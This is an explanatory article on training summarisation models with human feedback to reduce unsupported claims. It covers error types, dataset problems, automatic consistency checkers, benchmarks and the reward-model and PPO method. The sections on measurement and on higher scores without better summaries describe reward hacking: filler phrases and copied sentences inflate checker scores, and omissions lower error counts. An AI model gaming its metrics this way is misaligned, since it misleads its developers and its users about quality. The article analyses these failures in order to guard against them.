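# Training language models on human feedback to keep them factually consistent

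## What factual consistency means and how models are trained on human feedback

Large language models are computer programs that generate text. People use them to summarise articles, medical notes and other documents, and to answer questions. Their output is usually fluent, but it can contain claims that the source document does not support, which researchers commonly call hallucinations. A summary is factually consistent when its source text supports everything in it. One way to improve factual consistency is to train the model on human feedback. People judge samples of the model's output, and developers adjust the model so that it produces more of what the judges preferred. The method became widely known through the chatbot ChatGPT, and summarisation was among its first uses with language models.

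### One news item, two errors

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, illustrate the problem with a short news item about a magnitude 4.8 earthquake north of the Italian city of Lucca. People felt it as far away as Milan and Florence, and there were no immediate reports of injuries or damage. The item also mentions that almost 300 people died in a 2009 earthquake at L'Aquila, in the central Abruzzo region. A faulty summary of the item places the Lucca earthquake in "central Italy" and reports at least seven deaths and over 100 injuries.

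The word "central" is an intrinsic error, a claim that misstates something in the source. The item mentions a central region only in connection with the 2009 disaster, so the summary has attached a detail of one event to another. Huang and colleagues consider this kind of mistake typical, as when a model given "Jenny likes dancing" and "Bob likes playing football" produces "Jenny likes playing football". The seven deaths are an extrinsic error, a claim that adds something the source does not contain.

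The line between intrinsic and extrinsic errors is not always sharp. The item includes the phrase "no immediate reports of injuries", so one could argue that the casualties contradict it rather than add to it. Annotators also find the two hard to tell apart. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) measured how well annotators agreed on whether a summary contained each kind of error, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.56 for extrinsic errors and only 0.19 for intrinsic ones.

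Nobody died in the Lucca earthquake as the item reports it, so the invented deaths look simply false. But an unsupported claim can also be true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article does not give the year of the election. The BBC's own one-sentence summary does, 2016, and so does a summary by one of the models in the study. The year is right. It is also an extrinsic error, because nothing in the article supports it. (The same model turned Goldsmith into "Zac Goldwin" and had him seeking the Labour nomination.)

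Factual accuracy is separate from factual consistency. A text is factually accurate if its claims are true, whether or not anyone supplied a source. A summary can be accurate but inconsistent with its article, like the one with the correct year, or consistent but inaccurate because it repeats the article's mistake.

Researchers disagree about whether a summary is at fault when it adds true information that isn't in the source. Maynez and colleagues would accept such additions when they improve the summary, as when a sports report draws on knowledge of the game. *HALoGEN* (2025), a benchmark of hallucinations, counts every unsupported statement in a summary as one, even if it is correct. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, chose a compromise for hospital patients: the doctors' notes had to support every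 statement about the patient, but general advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed, needed no support. *HALoGEN*'s strict rule has the practical advantage that anyone with the source can apply it without doing research.

The vocabulary has shifted since 2020, as models moved from set tasks to open-ended answers with no source document. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses "extrinsic" for output not grounded in the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition determines what a benchmark measures, so two hallucination rates may not be comparable. The older meaning still works best for summaries, because they can be checked against their source.

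### How a model learns to write

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The article influences the output only as part of the text used to compute these probabilities. The model has no separate step for comparing the finished sentence with the article.

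Pretraining sets those probabilities. Developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers inside it, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting program continues text. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009.

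Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that pretraining leads to errors even when the training data contain none. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer them from other text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once in the training text, the theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least a fifth of the birthdays wrong.

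Supervised fine-tuning comes next. It uses the same training rule as pretraining, but the data are example inputs, each followed by a good output. For summarisation, the input is an article and the output is a reference summary, the human-written summary stored with the article in a dataset. The model is trained to predict only the tokens of the summary, and the adjustments are typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining. The model learns to imitate the examples, including their flaws.

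### What imitation teaches

The best-documented case is XSum, a dataset built to encourage models to reword an article instead of copying sentences from it. For *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) collected 226,711 BBC articles published between 2010 and 2017. Each article opened with an introductory sentence, usually written by its author. They used that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source text.

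An article's opening sentence often contains news that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so it is not quite a summary. In one example from XSum, the opening sentence reports that a man and a child died when a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal. The rest of the article begins with the authorities naming the beach where "the incident" took place, because a reader would already know which incident. About 36% of the distinct words in XSum's reference summaries do not occur in the matching articles, compared with 17% in a similar dataset from CNN. Narayan and colleagues took this as a sign of rewording, which it partly was, but counting new words cannot distinguish rewording from new information.

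Maynez and colleagues separated extrinsic from intrinsic errors by hand, using 500 articles from XSum. Three trained annotators marked every unsupported stretch of each summary, and a summary counted as faulty only if all three marked at least one of the same words. By that fairly conservative test, 76.9% of the reference summaries contained unsupported content. An extrinsic error appeared in 73.1% of them and an intrinsic one in 7.4%, with some overlap.

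When the reference summary contains "2016" and the article does not, training makes the model more likely to write a year that is not in the article. XSum has about 204,000 training examples, and if the sample is representative, roughly three in four of them reward adding unsupported content. The four models that Maynez and colleagues tested, all trained on XSum, put unsupported content in 73% to 79% of their summaries, about the same share as the journalists. The models had learned to add detail as the journalists did, but without the journalists' knowledge. The researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were true without checking them, but they did check the models' additions and found that over 90% of the extrinsic errors were false.

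The dataset does not explain all the errors. Intrinsic errors appeared in 17% to 20% of the models' summaries, more than twice the rate in the references, so the models also introduced errors by misrepresenting the articles. Similar error rates in the references and the models' summaries do not prove that one caused the other.

In a more direct test by Hegselmann and colleagues, two medical students in their final years of training marked 286 unsupported facts in 100 hospital discharge summaries written by doctors. Most were not mistakes, since doctors often know things that aren't in the notes. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2, an open model, on the original summaries and another on the same summaries with the unsupported facts removed or replaced. On 20 new patients, the first copy averaged 2.60 unsupported facts per summary and the second 1.55, while both left out about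 the same number of key facts. In one example, the copy trained on the originals wrote that a patient should raise her dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, to an amount that appeared nowhere in the notes. Twenty patients is a small sample, but the two copies differed only in their training data, and cleaning 100 examples reduced unsupported facts by about 40%. GPT-4, a stronger model that was given only five examples in its prompt, improved less, from 0.70 with original examples to 0.40 with cleaned ones. It averaged 0.45 with no examples, so the original examples may have made its summaries worse.

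Cleaning the data automatically is cheaper, but the results are mixed. *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) describes a filter that flags names and similar items in a reference summary that don't appear in the article. Deleting the sentences that contain them lowered the hallucination rate by 26.8% on CNN data. On XSum, where each summary is a single sentence and the whole example has to be removed, the rate fell by 3.3%.

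The training rule has a second weakness, which clean data would not fix. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, observe that imitation does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. Suppose the reference summary reads "the quake struck north of Lucca". The model gives 60% of its probability to "struck" and 40% to "hit", and later 60% to "north" and 40% to "south". The penalty is the same for both words because it depends only on the probability given to the reference token, even though a reader would find "hit" harmless and "south" wrong.

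Training also differs from use. During fine-tuning, the model always continues text written by a human, but in use it continues its own text. If it makes a mistake early on, everything it writes afterward is based partly on that mistake.

### Training on judgements

In feedback training, a model learns from judgments of its own output instead of from text to copy. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used this method to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Their procedure has four steps, which most later versions share.

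1. Sample outputs. The team starts with a model that can already do the task, normally after supervised fine-tuning, and generates several outputs for each input. Stiennon and colleagues mixed summaries from their current model with some from its starting version and with the reference summaries.
2. Collect judgements. A labeller reads the post and two summaries of it and chooses the better one. The published dataset contains 64,832 of these comparisons.
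3. Turn the judgements into a training signal. People cannot score every output that training generates, so a second model, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to predict their choices and gives any new summary a score. Some later methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), do without a reward model and train on the pairs directly.
4. Update the model. The model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The team can then sample from the improved model and go round again.

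Training on human feedback is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when it uses a reward model and reinforcement learning, in which the language model learns from scores rather than from examples to copy. According to Lambert, RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The procedure can penalise a wrong name more heavily than an unusual synonym, but only if the judges notice the wrong name and mind it, so their instructions matter a great deal. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which the labellers' idea of quality differed from the researchers', and the model learned to write summaries that the labellers rated highly and the researchers thought fairly poor. To prevent this in their own project, they gave labellers detailed instructions, set up a shared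 chat room and checked the work constantly. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). For factual consistency, researchers have to decide whether to ask judges for an overall preference or specifically about unsupported claims, and whether true additions count against a summary.

Judges can give feedback by comparing outputs, scoring them one by one, marking the faulty words or writing a correction. They usually compare outputs, but Lambert notes that the preferred output is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. If one summary has three invented claims and the other has one, the second wins the comparison, and nothing in the result shows that it still contains a false claim.

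Judgements work best on text from the model in training or a closely related one, because models differ in their tendencies. An old dataset of another model's errors may be a poor substitute. New human judgements are expensive, and many teams use judgements from AI systems instead. Lambert's example of a smaller contract with a data supplier comes to about $500,000 over six weeks. Expert judgements also take time, and the medical annotators in the hospital study needed 12 to 18 minutes to mark the errors in one summary.

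Finally, the team has to decide how long to train and what to measure along the way. A reward model only approximates the human judges, and with enough training its scores can keep rising while the summaries get worse. Counting unsupported claims is not enough either, because a model can lower the count by leaving things out. The team also needs to measure coverage, meaning how much of the important information in the source reaches the summary.

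## Measuring whether a summary is supported by its source

Before training a model to make fewer unsupported claims, a team needs a way to count them. People can check a summary against its source claim by claim, but this is slow. Software is much faster, but it makes mistakes that a model can learn to exploit during training.

### Checking by hand

Checking a summary carefully means splitting it into claims, looking in the source for evidence on each claim, and marking the claim as supported or unsupported. The faulty summary of the Lucca earthquake contains five claims.

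| Claim | Evidence in the article | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| An earthquake struck Italy | A quake struck north of Lucca | Supported |
| It struck central Italy | Lucca is the only location given for this quake | Unsupported |
| It was powerful | Magnitude 4.8, felt in Milan and Florence | Debatable |
| It killed at least seven people | No deaths mentioned for this quake | Unsupported |
| It injured more than 100 | No immediate reports of injuries | Unsupported |

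The word "powerful" is hard to judge. Huang and colleagues consider it an exaggeration, but people did feel the earthquake in Milan. Two careful checkers may mark the claim differently unless the instructions cover overstatement.

The instructions must also specify what counts as evidence. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares summaries by people and by language models, using four programs that look up each claim in outside sources. The human summaries scored higher, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, whereas earlier studies had found the models' summaries more consistent. Human writers more often add outside information to give context, while models more often make information up. A check against the source alone counts both as errors, which puts human writers at a disadvantage.

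Evaluators can use the marks to report the share of claims that are unsupported or the share of summaries with at least one unsupported claim, and the two numbers can be very different. If 5% of claims are unsupported and errors are independent, the chance that all ten claims in a summary are supported is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 0.60. About 40% of ten-claim summaries would then contain an unsupported claim, so one team could report an error rate of 5% and another a rate of 40% for the same model. Real errors tend to cluster, since a model that confuses two people may do so again in the next sentence, and the same 5% of unsupported claims then affects fewer summaries.

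Many datasets ask people for one verdict on the whole summary rather than on each claim. By the usual definition, a single unsupported sentence should make that verdict negative. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found signs that people instead pass a summary when most of it is supported. They had five open language models mark every sentence of the summaries in four widely used benchmarks, then computed two results for each summary: a strict verdict, which fails if any sentence fails, and the average of the sentence marks. On two benchmarks, the average matched the human verdicts better for all five models, and on the other two it did so for three of the five. For the most accurate model on HaluEval, the largest benchmark, the correlation with the human verdicts was 0.47 for the average and 0.39 for the strict verdict.

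The models' own mistakes could produce the same pattern, because a single false alarm can change a strict verdict but barely changes an average. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had an annotator mark 492 sentences by hand. A proof in the paper shows how high the models' error rates would have to be to explain the pattern, and the measured rates were lower. The researchers also reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries that people had passed, and 61 were unsupported. People were similarly lenient within sentences, passing some that contained an unsupported detail. A team that wants strict labels should therefore ask people to mark each claim.

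Having people check whether summaries are supported by their sources takes many labels. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) used 2,625 human verification labels, about 22 per summary, to test an automatic checker on 120 summaries of conversations. Training can generate many thousands of summaries, so most checking has to be automatic.

### Word overlap

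ROUGE, the traditional automatic measure of summary quality, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. It measures factual consistency poorly because a small change in wording can reverse the meaning. Huang and colleagues give the example of "I am having vacation in Hawaii" and "I am not having vacation in Hawaii". All six words of the first sentence appear in the second, as do four of its five pairs of neighbouring words.

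ROUGE also ignores the source. In the BBC example, including the year 2016 raises a summary's score because the reference summary includes it, although the article does not. When most of the reference summaries contain unsupported content, as in XSum, better consistency can lower the score. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2025) trained four models on two datasets to favour summaries that automatic consistency checkers rated higher. In all eight cases, the score on AlignScore, which compares the summary with its source, rose and the ROUGE score fell, so a team choosing by ROUGE would have kept the earlier version. On XSum, BART, an older and fairly small model, rose from 61.9 to 86.6 on AlignScore and fell from 36.4 to 33.9 on ROUGE.

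Comparing the summary's words with the source instead of the reference solves only part of the problem. "Jenny likes playing football" uses only words from the two sentences about Jenny and Bob, but it is wrong.

Some early checkers compared facts rather than words. They extracted triples of subject, relation and object from both texts and counted the matches. Huang and colleagues point out that "Obama was born in Hawaii" and "Hawaii is the birthplace of Obama" give different triples, so a simple comparison misses the match. A fixed list of relations makes the triples comparable, but then the checker can only handle facts that fit a relation on the list.

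### Questions and entailment

Question-answering checkers treat the summary as a set of answers. A program picks out names and key phrases in the summary, such as "central Italy", and a model writes a question for each, such as "Where did the earthquake strike?" A second model answers each question using only the source, in this case with "north of Lucca", and the checker compares the two answers. The comparison shows which detail is wrong, but running several models for every summary takes a lot of compute. A summary can also score badly because the first model wrote a confusing question.

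An entailment model classifies whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. To check a summary, the model takes the source as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. In principle this covers both intrinsic and extrinsic errors, but the first entailment checkers worked poorly on summaries. Their training premises were one or a few sentences long, not whole articles, and the models had learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment.

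Researchers responded with better training data and shorter premises. To train FactCC, a checker for news summaries, its developers paraphrased sentences from articles to produce correct examples, and negated them or swapped names to produce incorrect ones. According to Huang and colleagues, this approach is weak because simple rules cannot reproduce all the errors that models make. SummaC, another entailment checker, divides the source into pieces and compares each summary sentence with each piece.

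AlignScore works similarly, using a model trained on data from many tasks, including entailment, question answering and paraphrase detection. It splits the source into chunks of a few hundred words and the summary into sentences. It scores each sentence against every chunk and keeps the highest score. The final score is the average over the sentences, so one serious error in a long summary may barely lower it. If nine sentences score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the summary gets 0.86. A claim that relies on two distant parts of the source may also score too low, because no single chunk supports it.

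### Language models as judges

The newest approach is to give a general-purpose language model the source and a claim and ask whether the source supports the claim. The prompt can also include examples. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces FaithJudge, which gives the model examples of hallucinations that people have already marked.

Researchers test judges by comparing their labels with human labels. Percentage agreement can mislead. If people label 5% of claims as unsupported, a judge that passes every claim agrees with them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for that judge and 1 for perfect agreement.

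*DocScope* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long documents, found that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with human labels on factual consistency about 91% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77 to 0.79. Judging cost 1.6 to 3.2 cents per question. Some of the disagreement may come from the human labels, because the annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.61 on a similar scale.

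The choice of annotator can matter as much as the choice of model. For *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two people labelled separate sets of about 100 claims each from AI search answers. Three language models agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of the claims and with the other on 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied a stricter standard for overstatement.

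On meeting summaries, people still agree with one another more often than with a language model judge. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) compared two annotators and a language model on 741 facts. The annotators agreed on 91% to 92% of them, with a kappa of 0.79 to 0.84, depending on the quality they were judging. The model was about as good as a person at judging completeness, but worse at judging whether the meeting supported a fact. Smaller judges make more mistakes. On Zhang and colleagues' hand-marked sentences, the best of the five open models, Qwen3-32B, was wrong 10% to 14% of the time, depending on the benchmark, and Llama-3.1-8B was wrong up to 29% of the time.

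On benchmarks with one human verdict per summary, a checker can rank highly by missing the same isolated errors that people missed, so high agreement with human labels does not always mean that the checker is strict. Zhang and colleagues confirmed errors in summaries that people had approved, including invented details, swapped names, distorted events, overstatement and statements attributed to the wrong person.

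Checkers have particular trouble when a summary's wording gives no clue about whether the source supports it. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, trained a simple classifier to predict human labels from surface features such as word overlap. They called a summary hard if the classifier was confidently wrong about it. They tested six checkers: the question-based QuestEval; the specialised models SummaC, AlignScore, UniEval and MiniCheck; and GPT-4o-mini as a judge. All six did worse on the hard summaries than on the easy ones.

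A language model can also judge a claim by what it learned in training rather than by the source. Ramprasad and Wallace tested for this by changing a fact in Wikipedia articles. When the article was accurate, GPT-4o-mini rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. When the article was false and the unsupported summary was true, the rate rose to 3.1%. The effect is small, and GPT-4o-mini is much weaker than the judges of 2026. But it matters for extrinsic errors that are true, such as the election year in the Goldsmith summary, because a judge that has learned the year may pass it.

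### How a checker's mistakes distort the count

A checker that is right 90% of the time can still produce mostly false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 claims (5%) are unsupported, a checker with 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of unsupported claims) and 90% specificity (it passes 90% of supported claims) will flag 45 unsupported claims and 95 supported ones. Only 45 of its 140 flags, about 32%, are correct, but when it passes a claim, it is right more than 99% of the time.

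If half the claims were unsupported, 90% of the same checker's alarms would be correct. The study of AI search used samples in which one of its judges had rated equal numbers of claims supported and unsupported, so its agreement figures may not hold for ordinary text, where errors are usually rarer. Longer summaries are also more likely to trigger a false alarm. If the checker's mistakes are independent, a summary with ten claims, all supported, has a 35% chance of passing without an alarm.

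The false alarms hide progress as well. With 5% of claims unsupported, this checker flags 14% of all claims. If training halves the true rate to 2.5%, the checker still flags 12%. A team that has measured the checker's sensitivity and specificity on a hand-marked sample can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the original model, the correction gives (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.05, the correct value. The correction works only if the checker is as accurate on the new text as it was on the sample. Training a model to score well with that checker can change how accurate the checker is on the model's text.

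### Higher scores without better summaries

Ramprasad and Wallace found that they could raise many checkers' scores without changing any facts. They looked for word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries and built the phrase "the document discusses" from them. They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary followed from the document. These phrases alone scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on SummaC, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding them to the end of a real summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors did. In one example, chosen for its large effect, a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release in Britain rose from 0.33 to 0.76 on AlignScore.

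Copying a random sentence from the source into a faulty summary also tended to help, often raising its score at least as much as fixing the fault. This is expected for a checker that averages over sentences, because if two sentences score 0 and 1, adding a third that scores 1 raises the average from 0.50 to 0.67. GPT-4o-mini was much less affected by the filler phrases and the copied sentences.

The researchers added this text themselves, so the experiment does not show that a model would learn the same tricks in training. But if a model produced such a phrase and a checker's score was the reward, training would reinforce it. A team should therefore test a model with at least one metric that it kept out of training altogether. Ye and colleagues, for example, trained with SummaC and SBERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, and tested with AlignScore and FactCC.

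Even a separate metric can have the same weaknesses. SummaC and AlignScore work in similar ways, and the same filler phrases raised both scores. A better safeguard is to combine different kinds of checker and have people mark the claims in a sample of summaries from before and after training.

### Scores on tests with a supplied source

Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection software, runs a widely cited leaderboard for summarisation. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance, some as long as 32,000 tokens. Vectara prompts the model to use only the information in the article and to keep the summary under 20% of the article's length. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. If a model declines to summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the hallucination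 rate and separately reports the share of articles the model summarised.

When Vectara introduced this version of the test in late 2025, the detector flagged 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's summaries as unsupported, the lowest rate of any model. The rate was 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and generally much more capable model, and above 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Longer and more complex articles led to more errors. Some of the differences between models could reflect writing style. At most 3.3% of Flash-Lite's summaries can be false alarms, but the detector may be less accurate on summaries that another model words differently.

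FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, is a stricter test. The model has to answer a request using a long document, and the request may call for finding facts, explaining something or summarising. As Google DeepMind (2024) described the first version, the answer must be comprehensive as well as fully attributable to the document, so a model cannot succeed by saying very little. Three language models from different companies acted as judges, to reduce the risk that a judge would favour answers from its own family of models. The second version also requires answers based only on the document, according to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gave these results in December 2025, with 95% confidence intervals:

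| Model | Answers that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% ± 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% ± 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% ± 3.3 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% ± 2.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% ± 2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2% ± 2.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro again did worse than an older Gemini model, although it had the best overall score on the four FACTS tests, which also cover search, images and answers from memory. Both sets of results are about a year old and do not include models released in 2026.

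Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the time on FACTS Grounding but 13.6% of the time on Vectara's test. The two tests use different documents and judges, and FACTS also fails incomplete answers. Answer length may also contribute to the gap. If a model made 20 independent claims per answer and 98% of its claims were supported, about a third of its answers would contain an unsupported claim.

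## Training a summariser on people's overall preferences

Stiennon and colleagues asked people which of two summaries was better overall, with accuracy as one consideration among several. They trained their models on these choices rather than on a consistency checker's score.

### Posts, labellers and instructions

The source texts were Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, marked "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". The researchers started with about three million posts and removed duplicates, posts longer than 512 tokens, and posts from forums that a general reader would not understand. They kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the influence of length on the comparisons. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships.

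The researchers avoided the more popular CNN and Daily Mail news data because copying an article's first three sentences works so well there. Labellers gave the copied sentences an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summaries 5.54. The researchers examined 20 cases where the copied sentences scored at least three points higher, and found that 10 of the reference summaries contained information that was not in the article. These labellers marked down unsupported content, at least when they could see the article and the addition was obvious.

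The team fine-tuned pretrained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate the posters' summaries, then collected the 64,832 comparisons. According to OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, about 80 contractors did the labelling and were paid by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged. Each began with paid practice and feedback on their choices. For each pair, labellers wrote down what the summaries seemed to say before reading the original post, because a reader who already knows the story may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. They then read the post and marked their preference on a nine-point scale, from confident in one summary to confident in the other.

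The instructions listed six qualities, with more weight on those near the top: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They gave no fixed rule for trading one quality against another. In one hard case, a woman whose mother had left her when she was a teenager dreaded crying in front of her future mother-in-law while shopping for a wedding dress. One summary described her as having doubts about trying on dresses, which she had not quite said, and also mentioned her trouble with the bridesmaids. The other mentioned only that she expected to cry and offend her mother-in-law. The researchers considered the second summary entirely accurate but too narrow. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this example to show the conflict between accuracy and coverage, so it is not evidence of how often that conflict arises.

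The 77% agreement between labellers and researchers, and the 73% among researchers, come from comparisons of summaries by the smaller supervised model. Agreement fell to about 65% on the hardest pairs, in which the same feedback-trained model wrote both summaries. Across the training data, two labellers agreed 72% of the time. When three labellers judged the same pair, their majority choice matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. The team still collected only one label for most pairs because it preferred having more comparisons to having more reliable ones. Leaving out the labels that people were unsure about made the reward model less accurate.

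### Turning choices into scores

The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised summariser. The researchers added a final layer that produces a single number, the score r, from the post and the summary together. Because the post is part of the input, the score can in principle depend on whether the post supports the summary. The model learns from each comparison by reducing this loss:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

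The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that the labeller chose the preferred summary.

| Score gap | Predicted probability of the labeller's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |

Training widens the gap between the two summaries' scores in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong choice. A pair with a gap of 3 hardly changes the model, while a pair in the wrong order changes it a lot. If 73% of labellers would choose one summary over another, a gap of 1 gives the lowest average loss. The gap therefore reflects how lopsided the vote is, not how serious an error is. A mistake that most labellers overlook lowers a summary's score very little, even if it would be serious for someone who relied on the summary.

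The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The researchers set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0.

The reward model combines all six qualities into one score. Suppose it takes off 1 point for an invented detail and adds 1.5 points for mentioning the post's second main event. A summary with both scores 0.5 points higher than one with neither, and the model predicts that 62% of labellers would choose it.

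The researchers trained seven reward models of different sizes on different amounts of data. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new pairs by about 1.1%, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8%. When both summaries came from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, the larger reward model matched a labeller's choice 69.7% of the time. Another labeller matched it 70.8% of the time, so there was little room left for improvement on labels this noisy.

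Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the whole process with open models and the same data. Their reward model with 1 billion parameters predicted 63% of the choices in the validation set, and the one with 6.9 billion predicted 69%.

### The reward and its penalty

The next stage trains the summariser itself, which reinforcement learning researchers call the policy. Its reward for a summary is the score minus a penalty:

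R = r − β log(policy's probability of the summary / starting model's probability of it)

The starting model is the supervised summariser before feedback training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05. If the logarithm of the ratio is 10, the penalty is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, and the policy is about 22,000 times as likely as the starting model to write that exact summary. Because a summary's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, an average increase of 28% per token is enough to produce this ratio in a 40-token summary.

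The policy gains from a change that carries a penalty of 0.5 only if the new summary scores more than half a point higher than the old one. At a half-point difference, the reward model predicts that 62% of labellers would prefer the new summary.

The log ratio, averaged over the summaries that the policy writes, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The deduction is called the KL penalty. At the end of training, the divergence was 18 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger, so the average penalties were 0.9 and 0.7. Small changes in β had large effects on the divergence. In earlier runs with the smaller model, it was 3.8 with a β of 0.10 and 19 with a β of 0.05.

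The penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single way of writing, and it keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are meaningful. It does not check the summaries against the source text. If the starting model has learned from its reference summaries to add unsupported details, the penalty makes that habit harder to unlearn, just as it does with good grammar.

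### What PPO does with the reward

The researchers maximised the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017. It repeats four steps.

1. The policy writes a summary of each post in a batch, 512 posts for the smaller model and 256 for the larger.
2. The reward model scores the finished summaries, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. Another network, the value model, estimates after every token how much reward the rest of the summary will bring. Comparing these estimates with the actual reward gives each token an advantage, which is positive if things went better than expected from that point and negative if they went worse.
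4. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. It passes over the same batch four times, but a safeguard called clipping limits the change.

Huang and colleagues set the clipping limit at 20% in their reproduction. If a token had a probability of 0.40 when the policy generated it, raising that probability above 0.48 does not improve the training objective until the next batch. Because many small steps can still add up to a large change, the KL penalty limits the policy's total distance from the starting model.

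Stiennon and colleagues ran PPO for a million summaries. PPO needs no reference summaries, so they could use a larger set of 287,790 posts, including many whose own summaries they had filtered out. They gave the value model its own parameters because sharing them with the policy led to lower rewards.

The reward model scores only complete summaries. If a summary of the Lucca earthquake is good except for seven invented deaths, its score combines credit for the good parts with a deduction for the deaths. Only the value model's estimates, learned from many other summaries, help assign the deduction to the words about the deaths.

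### Results on Reddit posts and news

Labellers preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model to the posters' own 61% of the time. For a supervised model ten times as large, the figure was 43%, and for the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model it was about 70%.

Some of this preference came from length. Labellers tended to choose longer summaries, and the feedback models came to write near the upper end of the allowed length. To estimate the effect, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which systems had written the summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the lengths equal reduced the larger feedback model's 70% to 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size. The adjustment removes only the average effect of length, and it doesn't show whether longer summaries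 were better because they told the reader more. Longer summaries also risk more factual errors, because each added claim could be wrong.

Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence (how easily the summary reads on its own) and overall quality. The feedback models beat the supervised models on all four, and coverage improved most. The larger feedback model received a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the reference summaries. The paper charts the accuracy ratings but doesn't give the numbers. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that the models could still write inaccurate summaries.

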